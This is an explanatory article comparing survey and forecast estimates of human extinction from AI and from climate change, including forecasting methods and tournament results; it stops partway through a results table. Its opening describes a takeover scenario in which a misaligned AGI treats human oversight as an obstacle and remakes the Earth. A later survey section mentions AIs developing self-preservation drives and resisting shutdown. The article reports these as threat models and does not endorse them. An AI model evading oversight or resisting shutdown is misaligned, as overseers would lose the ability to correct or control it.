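# Comparing the Risk of Human Extinction from AI and from Climate Change: Surveys, Forecasts and the Limits of Long-Range Probabilities

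## What is being compared, and what a probability of extinction means

Human extinction means the end of the human species. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, judges extinction from natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes extremely unlikely. It finds far more uncertainty about the threats that people create, which include nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). People often ask whether AI or climate change is more likely to cause human extinction, and surveys, forecasting tournaments, individual researchers and chatbots all give percentages as answers.

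AI and climate change would have to cause human extinction in very different ways. In the AI scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction, developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that acts on its own and plans better than any person, and then lose control of it. If its goals did not fully match theirs, it might treat human oversight as an obstacle and remake the Earth's environment for its own purposes, killing people as a side effect. No such system exists yet, whereas climate change is already under way, and further warming would bring worse droughts, floods, heatwaves, famines and disease. Researchers dispute whether those harms could together kill everyone.

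AI or climate change could do great harm even if its probability of causing human extinction is low. A danger can kill tens of millions of people, and deserve enormous effort to prevent, while having almost no chance of ending the species.

### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

To cause human extinction, a disaster would have to reach nearly everyone, in every climate and on every remote island, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. Some studies count any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, so that someone could in principle check a forecast. If a disaster killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, about 800,000 would remain. That is 160 times the threshold, so a forecast of extinction would be wrong.

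Researchers use "global catastrophe" for something less extreme than extinction, and they disagree about the threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another of deaths equal to 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of a 2022 forecasting tournament with its organisers, says the tournament used a stricter definition, the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

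That five-year limit matters a lot for climate change. Suppose that heat and failing harvests kill 800 million people out of 8 billion, spread evenly over fifty years. That is 80 million deaths in any five-year period, or 1% of the starting population, but the definition requires more than 10%. Even if half the deaths fell in the worst five years, the toll would reach only 5%. A pandemic that killed 801 million people in two years would count. Forecasters who use this definition may therefore give climate change a low probability partly because they expect it to kill slowly.

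Most people might survive an existential catastrophe. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia that never ends. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples relevant to both AI and climate change. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme warming might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction happen sooner. It would also be an existential catastrophe if an AI permanently took all power from humans but left them alive. A plague that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies recovered.

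Permanence is hard to establish. Greaves points out that an observer living just after a seemingly permanent takeover could not know for certain that it would last. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, go further and argue that the concept of existential risk is too vague to settle whether climate change qualifies. They prefer to specify what is at stake, using "extinction" for the risk to humanity as a whole and "collapse" for the risk to global industrial society.

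Public debate about AI mostly uses an even looser word, "doom", and AI researchers share estimates of its probability, or "p(doom)". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios puts Elon Musk's p(doom) at around 20%, and reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, sees a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Because these figures may refer to different outcomes, they can't establish whether the two men disagree.

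### Direct and indirect causes

Warming could kill people directly, through heat and crop failure across the whole planet. It could also kill indirectly. For example, it might dry up a shared river and so help to start a war between two nuclear-armed states. Someone who classifies deaths by their immediate cause would attribute the deaths in that war to nuclear weapons and none of them to climate change.

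Much of the disagreement about climate change and extinction depends on whether the risk includes warming's effect on other threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk of extinction looks very low, and that Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have barely explored the worst cases and that warming may aggravate other threats. Both could be right. Beard and Kemp would ask how much climate change adds to the overall risk in a given scenario. They think "is climate change an existential risk?" is the wrong question, because warming will almost certainly act alongside other drivers of risk. In their example, 3 °C of warming could be manageable in a world of cooperation, trust and good technology for adapting, but catastrophic in a world of conflict, inequality and mass-produced autonomous weapons.

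Climate change's contribution to the risk of a global catastrophe is the difference between the risk with strong warming and the risk without it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century were 9% with strong warming and 7% without it. Climate change would then contribute 2 percentage points, even if none of the extra catastrophes looked like a climate disaster. Contributions measured this way need not add up to the total. If a war needed both a drought and nuclear weapons to happen, removing either would have prevented it, so the war counts in full toward the contribution of each.

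AI could also lead to extinction indirectly. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three pathways from AI to catastrophe, of which only loss of control is specific to AI. The other two are AI making war more destructive or escalation more likely, and AI advancing sciences such as biology faster than anyone can govern them. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, one forecaster might attribute the deaths to AI and another to biological weapons. A comparison that counts every route for AI but only the direct effects of warming is biased toward finding AI the greater risk.

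### Subjective probability, calibration and the Brier score

An insurer can use records of past fires to estimate that 1 house in 500 will burn this year. No such records exist for human extinction, so a figure such as "10% by 2100" is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. Philosophers use such numbers to model states of opinion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. Two informed people can hold different subjective probabilities for the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate for AI is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such figures is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports.

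Even when probabilities are guesses, they must be consistent with each other. If humanity is extinct by 2050, it is also extinct by 2100, so the probability of extinction by 2100 cannot be lower than the probability by 2050. Extinction is also a kind of existential catastrophe, so someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction this century must give at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe over the same period.

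A consistent forecaster can still be a bad one, and there are two common tests of how good a forecaster is. One is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given 10% should happen about 10% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* records the objection that one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another but further from the truth on every event.

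Suppose it rained on three days out of ten. Ana forecast a 30% chance of rain every day, while Ben forecast 60% on the three wet days and 20% on the seven dry ones. Ana was perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of the days she gave a 30% chance. Ben was poorly calibrated, because it rained on all of his 60% days and none of his 20% days. But Ben's forecasts were more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because they were higher on the days it rained.

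The Brier score picks up the difference. In the form that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where f is the forecast, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 means complete confidence in the wrong answer every time. Ana's error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on a wet day and 0.3² = 0.09 on a dry one, which averages to 0.21 over the ten days. Ben's errors are 0.16 and 0.04, and his average is 0.076.

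The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*, Brier (1950) scored ten actual forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. They scored 0.19, while forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. His figures are half as large on the modern scale, at 0.095 and 0.21.

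Glenn Brier wanted a scoring method that would not give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs, and squared error has this property. Someone who believes the probability is p but announces f expects a squared error of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. But a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, and *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) observes that the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve.

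### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens first. Conditional and unconditional forecasts can differ greatly even when the same people give both. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Hadshar reports that, among participants who also answered a survey afterwards, the median superforecaster had put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. Told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the same group gave a median of 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The wording of extinction differed slightly between the two questions, which may account for a little of the change.

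An unconditional probability equals the chance of the condition times the risk if it holds, plus the chance that it fails times the risk if it fails. A person who held both of the superforecasters' figures, 1% if AGI arrives by 2070 and 0.225% unconditionally, could therefore give AGI by 2070 a chance of at most 22.5%, because 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%. Group medians need not obey this rule, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the unconditional figure was low in good part because the superforecasters doubted AGI would arrive by 2070. For a reader who now thinks AGI by 2070 is almost certain, the conditional figures are more relevant.

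Climate forecasts often have a similar unstated condition. A claim about what happens at 4 °C of warming applies only if warming reaches 4 °C. To turn it into a forecast, the probability of the outcome at 4 °C has to be multiplied by the probability of reaching 4 °C.

### Converting between horizons

The horizon of a forecast is the date by which the event must have happened. To compare a figure for 2100 with a figure for 2050, people usually assume a constant hazard, meaning the same chance each year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If that annual chance is h, the probability of getting through T years without the event is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. That product must equal 1 − P, where P is the probability of the event over the whole T years. Solving for h, and then running the same multiplication for a shorter period of t years, gives

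probability over t years = 1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

If the annual hazard is constant, a 10% probability of extinction over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.14% a year. The probability of extinction in the first 25 years is then 1 − 0.9^(25/74), or about 3.5%.

Engineers use the same model for machine parts. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's reliability handbook, recommends it for the long middle stretch of a component's life, after early failures and before wear sets in. The model also suits some natural processes, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter, but the risks from AI and climate change don't much resemble these processes.

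The hazard from a new technology may be close to zero until someone builds a dangerous version, and then jump. Afterwards it might fall, if people learn to control the technology, or stay high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how much this timing matters. The institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The two groups gave fairly similar chances that AI would do severe harm of some kind, from very low well-being to extinction, within the next thousand years. The median was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The worried group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium.

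The tournament's AI experts did not assume a constant yearly risk either. Their median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. Spread evenly from 2022, that implies about 0.3% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050. The experts did give about 1.1% for 2050, but they gave 0.02% for 2030.

The natural guess is that the hazard from warming rises over time, because greenhouse gases build up and raise temperatures. If the hazard grew in proportion to the time elapsed, the same 10% by 2100 would mean only about 1.2% in the first 25 years, a third of the figure for a constant hazard. If all the risk fell before the end of 2051, the first 25 years would carry the full 10%. No one has measured how the hazard of extinction from warming changes over time, and it need not rise in step with temperature. Beard and Kemp argue that the same temperature could be far more dangerous in one kind of society than in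 another.

NIST handles a changing rate by dividing the period into pieces, each with its own constant rate. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 1% for the first ten years, 7% for the next twenty and 2% for the remaining 44. The chance of surviving all three periods is 0.99 × 0.93 × 0.98, or 90.2%, so the total risk is 9.8%. The risk over the first 25 years is about 6%.

Some forecasts are not tied to a calendar date. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, covers the five years after AGI arrives. The combined forecast of 142 participants was 2%. Converting that into a probability of extinction by 2050 would also require a forecast of when AGI arrives.

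### Four questions to ask of any number

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported the remark, which spread widely. Comparing such a figure with one for climate change requires knowing which outcome it refers to, by when, on what assumptions, and who gave it.

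Extinction here means that no humans are left alive. A probability of extinction is therefore a stronger claim than an equal p(doom) from someone who also counts loss of control as doom.

Hubinger's estimate of 10% in a decade runs to about 2036. If the hazard stayed constant, the probability would reach about 54% by 2100, but nothing in his statement supports that assumption. He called the risk from present models low and said that he feared superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arising from systems that improve themselves. The risk from a single transition of this kind would not necessarily recur every decade.

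Hubinger's estimate also depends on assumptions, although he did not state it as a conditional probability. He thought AI self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected, and that nobody yet had a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A reader who doubts that superintelligence will arrive by 2036 could share all his fears about it and still give a much lower figure.

The estimate comes from one specialist, Hubinger, who volunteered it in reply to a colleague's public resignation rather than as part of a panel or survey. The comparable figure for climate change would be one climate scientist's personal estimate of the probability that warming will kill everyone by 2036.

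## Surveys of AI researchers and of the public

Hubinger gave his estimate unprompted, and people who do that are probably more worried than their colleagues. Surveys can reduce this problem by asking a whole profession, including people who would never have volunteered a number. The best-known comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. Its question covered more than extinction, so the often-repeated claim based on it, that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, is not quite right.

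### The AI Impacts survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried in October 2023 to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of these researchers, 2,778 (15%) responded. The team kept the invitation vague about the topic to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk, and offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025.

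Grace has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Soon after the 2023 results appeared in the journal, she wrote a defence of the survey's methods, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". The newest published answers appear to be from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about the worst outcomes. For one, they assumed that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

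The other question was more direct. Grace's team randomly gave each person one of three versions, all about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, people estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause this. In the loss-of-control version, they estimated how likely it was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The third version was the same as the general one but covered only the next 100 years.

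| Outcome | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

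The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, was 5% on the general version, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. If ten researchers answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16%. Without the two most worried people, the mean would fall to about 5.6% and the median to 4%. Someone who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks should use the median. The mean is affected more by the people who think disaster is likely, so its usefulness depends on whether they might know something the others don't.

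Both figures are closer to probabilities of existential catastrophe than of extinction, because the wording includes permanent disempowerment. Grace says in the FAQ that she does not know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but that some evidence suggests the fraction is low. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes when they had the chance, and in her experience AI researchers tend to worry more about things other than extinction. Her team chose the broader wording to capture any outcome that amounted to the end of humanity's prospects.

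### How the answers moved with the wording

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for AI in general. The answers differed less than the medians did. If most people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. That share was 47% for AI in general and 51% for loss of control, and with groups of this size, the difference of four percentage points could be chance. Adding a 100-year deadline reduced the share from 47% to 41%, as it should have.

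The five-way question and the direct ones produced a bigger inconsistency. "Extremely bad" covers every terrible outcome, including extinction, and the five-way question also told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Both features should have raised the answers, but the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general version of the direct question. Some respondents may have thought that AI could do the damage before it reached that level. A simpler explanation is that people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes also think about the good and middling ones, whereas the direct question asks only about the disaster.

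The same researchers were far less consistent about dates. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation, which is nearly the same event. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations. The form of the question about tasks also affected the answers. People asked to name the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of people asked for the probability by each of several fixed dates implied 34 years.

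A forecast of extinction by 2050 or 2100 depends on when dangerous AI arrives, so it can't be much more reliable than the estimates of that arrival date. Grace and colleagues themselves treat the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

The timing forecasts also shifted quickly between surveys, while the typical view of the risk did not. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Expecting powerful AI sooner therefore does not automatically make researchers more pessimistic about it, and nobody can safely update the 2023 risk figures just because AI has advanced faster than respondents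 expected.

It is also unclear whether people who write "5%" mean 5%, since members of the public give far lower figures when they have to answer in odds. Grace thinks this is unlikely to explain her results. A researcher who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5, and many respondents wrote 10% or more.

### Who answered and who refused

About 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted took part. Of those, 47% gave at least 10% on the general version of the question, which is only 7% of everyone contacted. Based on the response rate alone, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7%, if all the nonrespondents would have given lower figures, to 92%, if all of them would have given at least 10%.

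Neither extreme is plausible, and the size of the bias depends on how much more willing worried people were to answer. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of 31% would show up in the survey as 47%. That would be a serious distortion, but nearly a third of the field would still give AI at least a 10% chance of ending or permanently disempowering humanity.

Grace offers several reasons to think the bias was smaller than this. About 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so hardly anyone quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers were probably no more than about a tenth of respondents. Most persuasively, the median among people who had given those effects little or no thought was also 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts can't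 account for the headline figure. This doesn't rule out a milder bias, in which slightly worried people were more likely to respond than indifferent ones.

Her team found two demographic biases with opposite effects. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

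Some non-respondents refused on principle. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". His main complaint was that some questions told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research that would properly assess each risk and benefit.

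Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject deserves at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of everything else. In the FAQ she adds that people used to say nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction, which would be reassuring if it were true. Her survey shows that some do worry, and it would show this even if all their forecasts were poor.

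Dietterich's point about assuming high-level machine intelligence applies to the five-way question but not to the direct questions, which did not include that assumption. The direct questions produced the higher means, so the assumption can't have inflated them. His broader point is harder to answer, and Grace largely accepts it, writing that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. They disagree mainly about whether rough estimates are worth publishing when newspapers will print them as findings about the risk itself.

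Other researchers raised narrower objections. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. The loss-of-control version of the question does name a cause, though a very broad one. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. Grace's team added four venues in 2023 and got similar answers from them, but none of the four specialises in ethics.

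### Other samples of experts

Several other surveys give very different impressions of what experts think, partly because the researchers polled different groups and partly because they asked different questions.

The closest comparison to the AI Impacts surveys is a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences. Grace and colleagues report that its 524 participants gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome. The AI Impacts median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, so the median can differ by a factor of 2.5 even when the respondents and wording are very similar. A 2022 survey of language-processing researchers did not ask for probabilities, but 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the target group took part.

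In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, about 10% of those he emailed. Most of those he contacted had published at a leading machine-learning conference, but he also wrote to PhD students, some of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

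The answers formed two clusters. One group of experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and expected it to develop drives toward self-preservation. Safety researchers in Field's survey gave the statement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" an average of 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. The survey included about ten safety researchers at most, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

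Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about the ideas behind the worry. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% of his respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts would help. But the causation could run the other way, because someone who thinks AI is just a tool has little reason to read about how it might resist shutdown.

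Many experts think that catastrophic risks from AI deserve concern and also that people overstate them. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. That is a reasonable position for someone who thinks the risk is 1% and keeps hearing 20%. Reporting only one of the two figures could therefore give a misleading picture of expert opinion.

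A larger survey, by a team at University College London (UCL), seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts survey. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests, and that surveys asking for the probability of a catastrophe hide the uncertainty and variety of scientific opinion.

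The two results are compatible. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity, and thinks it almost certain to spread false information, may well name false information as the main worry. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey had similar priorities. When Grace's team gave them a list of eleven possible harms, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other item. An open question shows which danger comes to mind first, but not how probable respondents think the others are. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that the answers were valuable for what they revealed about current perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power.

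The UCL survey is also more vulnerable to selection bias than its size suggests. Grace, who has an obvious interest in the comparison, points out that its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for hers, and that the team seems to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. A sample of four thousand makes random error tiny, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the 96% of researchers who didn't respond think differently.

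Estimates are highest among people who work on AI safety full time. In February 2026, 59 people at a gathering of AI safety leaders gave estimates that they agreed to make public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Their median was five times that of the AI authors, although the safety leaders' estimates covered a shorter period. A summary of the results does not specify AI as the cause, so the figures may include a little risk from other causes.

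Selection could produce much of this gap even if everyone answered honestly and carefully. People choose to work on AI safety partly because they already think the danger is great, and those who conclude that it is small tend to leave or never join, so a high median is to be expected in this group. The safety leaders may still be right. They have probably thought harder about the question than a typical conference author, and Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave somewhat higher figures. The AI authors may also be complacent about their own work. The surveys don't show how much of the gap comes from differences in knowledge and how much from selection.

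*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a further survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This view about policy can't be turned into a probability of extinction. One researcher might favour a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction, or because of unemployment, while another might accept a 10% risk because they expect AI to cure diseases.

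None of these surveys asked the same people, in the same words, how likely climate change is to end humanity. A climate question would have allowed a direct comparison and served as a control for the AI estimates. If AI researchers gave 5% for AI and 0.01% for climate change, the difference would show that they see a specific danger in AI. If they gave 5% for both, the figure would look more like a default answer to questions about remote disasters. Without that control, and with no comparable estimate from climate scientists, an AI researcher's 5% can't be used to rank the two risks.

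### What the public expects

Polling of the public allows at least a loose comparison between AI and climate change. When a UK poll asked people to name likely causes of human extinction in their own words, 58% named climate change and 9% named AI. But, as with the UCL survey, an open question measures what comes to mind, and climate change has been in the news for decades. Respondents who named climate change did not necessarily consider it more likely than AI to cause extinction, and they gave no probability for either.

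Closed questions about AI alone get much more alarming answers. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said the same about it becoming too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The gap between 53% and the UK's 9% doesn't measure how Americans and Britons differ, because the American question named the danger, while British respondents had to think of it themselves. A closed question about climate change might have raised its figure too.

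Many Americans who called it "somewhat likely" that AI would destroy humanity probably meant only that they couldn't rule it out. If they meant that the chance was better than even, then most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, which is hard to reconcile with how they live. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The poll therefore doesn't clearly show that the public is far more pessimistic than AI researchers, half of whom gave a probability of 5% or less. Of the researchers Grace's team asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the public were surprisingly close in how they assessed and prioritised AI's risks.

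Hubinger's warning was one of several from AI researchers in September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll that soon followed, in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk.

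The increase from 53% to two-thirds doesn't show that fear rose, because "moderate risk" is a weaker claim than "likely". Someone who put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% could sensibly call that a moderate risk, but would have had to answer "not likely" to YouGov a year earlier. To measure the effect of the warnings, a pollster would have to repeat the 2025 question word for word.

Later polls asked mostly what to do about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A September poll, reported in CBS News'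 *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. People can therefore want slower progress for reasons other than extinction. One truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

In the AP-NORC poll, most respondents considered it highly important for the government to minimise environmental harm as part of its handling of AI. People can hold that view because of the electricity that data centres use, so it does not show whether they think global warming or AI is more likely to cause human extinction.

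It is therefore unknown whether AI has overtaken climate change in the public's mind since September 2026. These polls show that concern about AI is widespread in the United States, but they don't establish that it is greater than concern about climate change. The UK result can't be used as a baseline for the American polls because it came from a different country and a different kind of question. Repeating the open question in the UK would show whether more people now think of AI first. A closed question would be needed to find out which danger they consider more probable, and it would have to use the same outcome, deadline and answer choices for AI and climate change.

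## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

A forecasting tournament can ask everyone how likely the same outcome is by the same date, give them months to think, and reward good forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most ambitious one about human extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. They forecast the risk of extinction from AI and from nuclear war in detail, but the organisers did not ask them to do the same for climate change.

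### How the tournament worked

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament. Participants all had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and to answer a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. The organisers spent about six months on the definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

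The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers combined the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and together wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash.

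Rewarding accuracy is fairly easy when a question resolves within a few years, and the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. But few people will work harder today for $10 paid in 2100, and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. So for the long-range questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

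For each long-range question, participants gave their own forecast and guessed what superforecasters and experts in the field would say, without seeing either group's answers. The organisers later gave higher scores to guesses that were closer to each group's answer, and the personal forecast did not affect the score. Suppose someone guessed that superforecasters would give a 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and that AI experts would give 4%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the guesses were too high by 0.62 and 1 percentage points.

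The method assumes that the best way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out what the evidence supports. It fails if the group isn't careful. Karger gives the example that someone paid to guess a random New York resident's view of a complicated question might just say 50%.

Karger and his colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on short-range questions, with 1,500 members of the public in three groups of 500. One group simply gave forecasts, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. Superforecasters have a good record on short-range questions, but if they all make the same mistake about 2100, reciprocal scoring will reward people for reproducing it.

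In the tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to estimate lower risks. Hadshar reports that the top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The corresponding medians for superforecasters were 0.088% and 0.38%. This is weak evidence that the lower forecasts are better, because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

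The tournament's published forecasts are mostly the personal ones. No one earned anything for the accuracy of a personal forecast about 2100, although the tournament as a whole was incentivised and people often describe these forecasts that way.

### The forecasts for AI

The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

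| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
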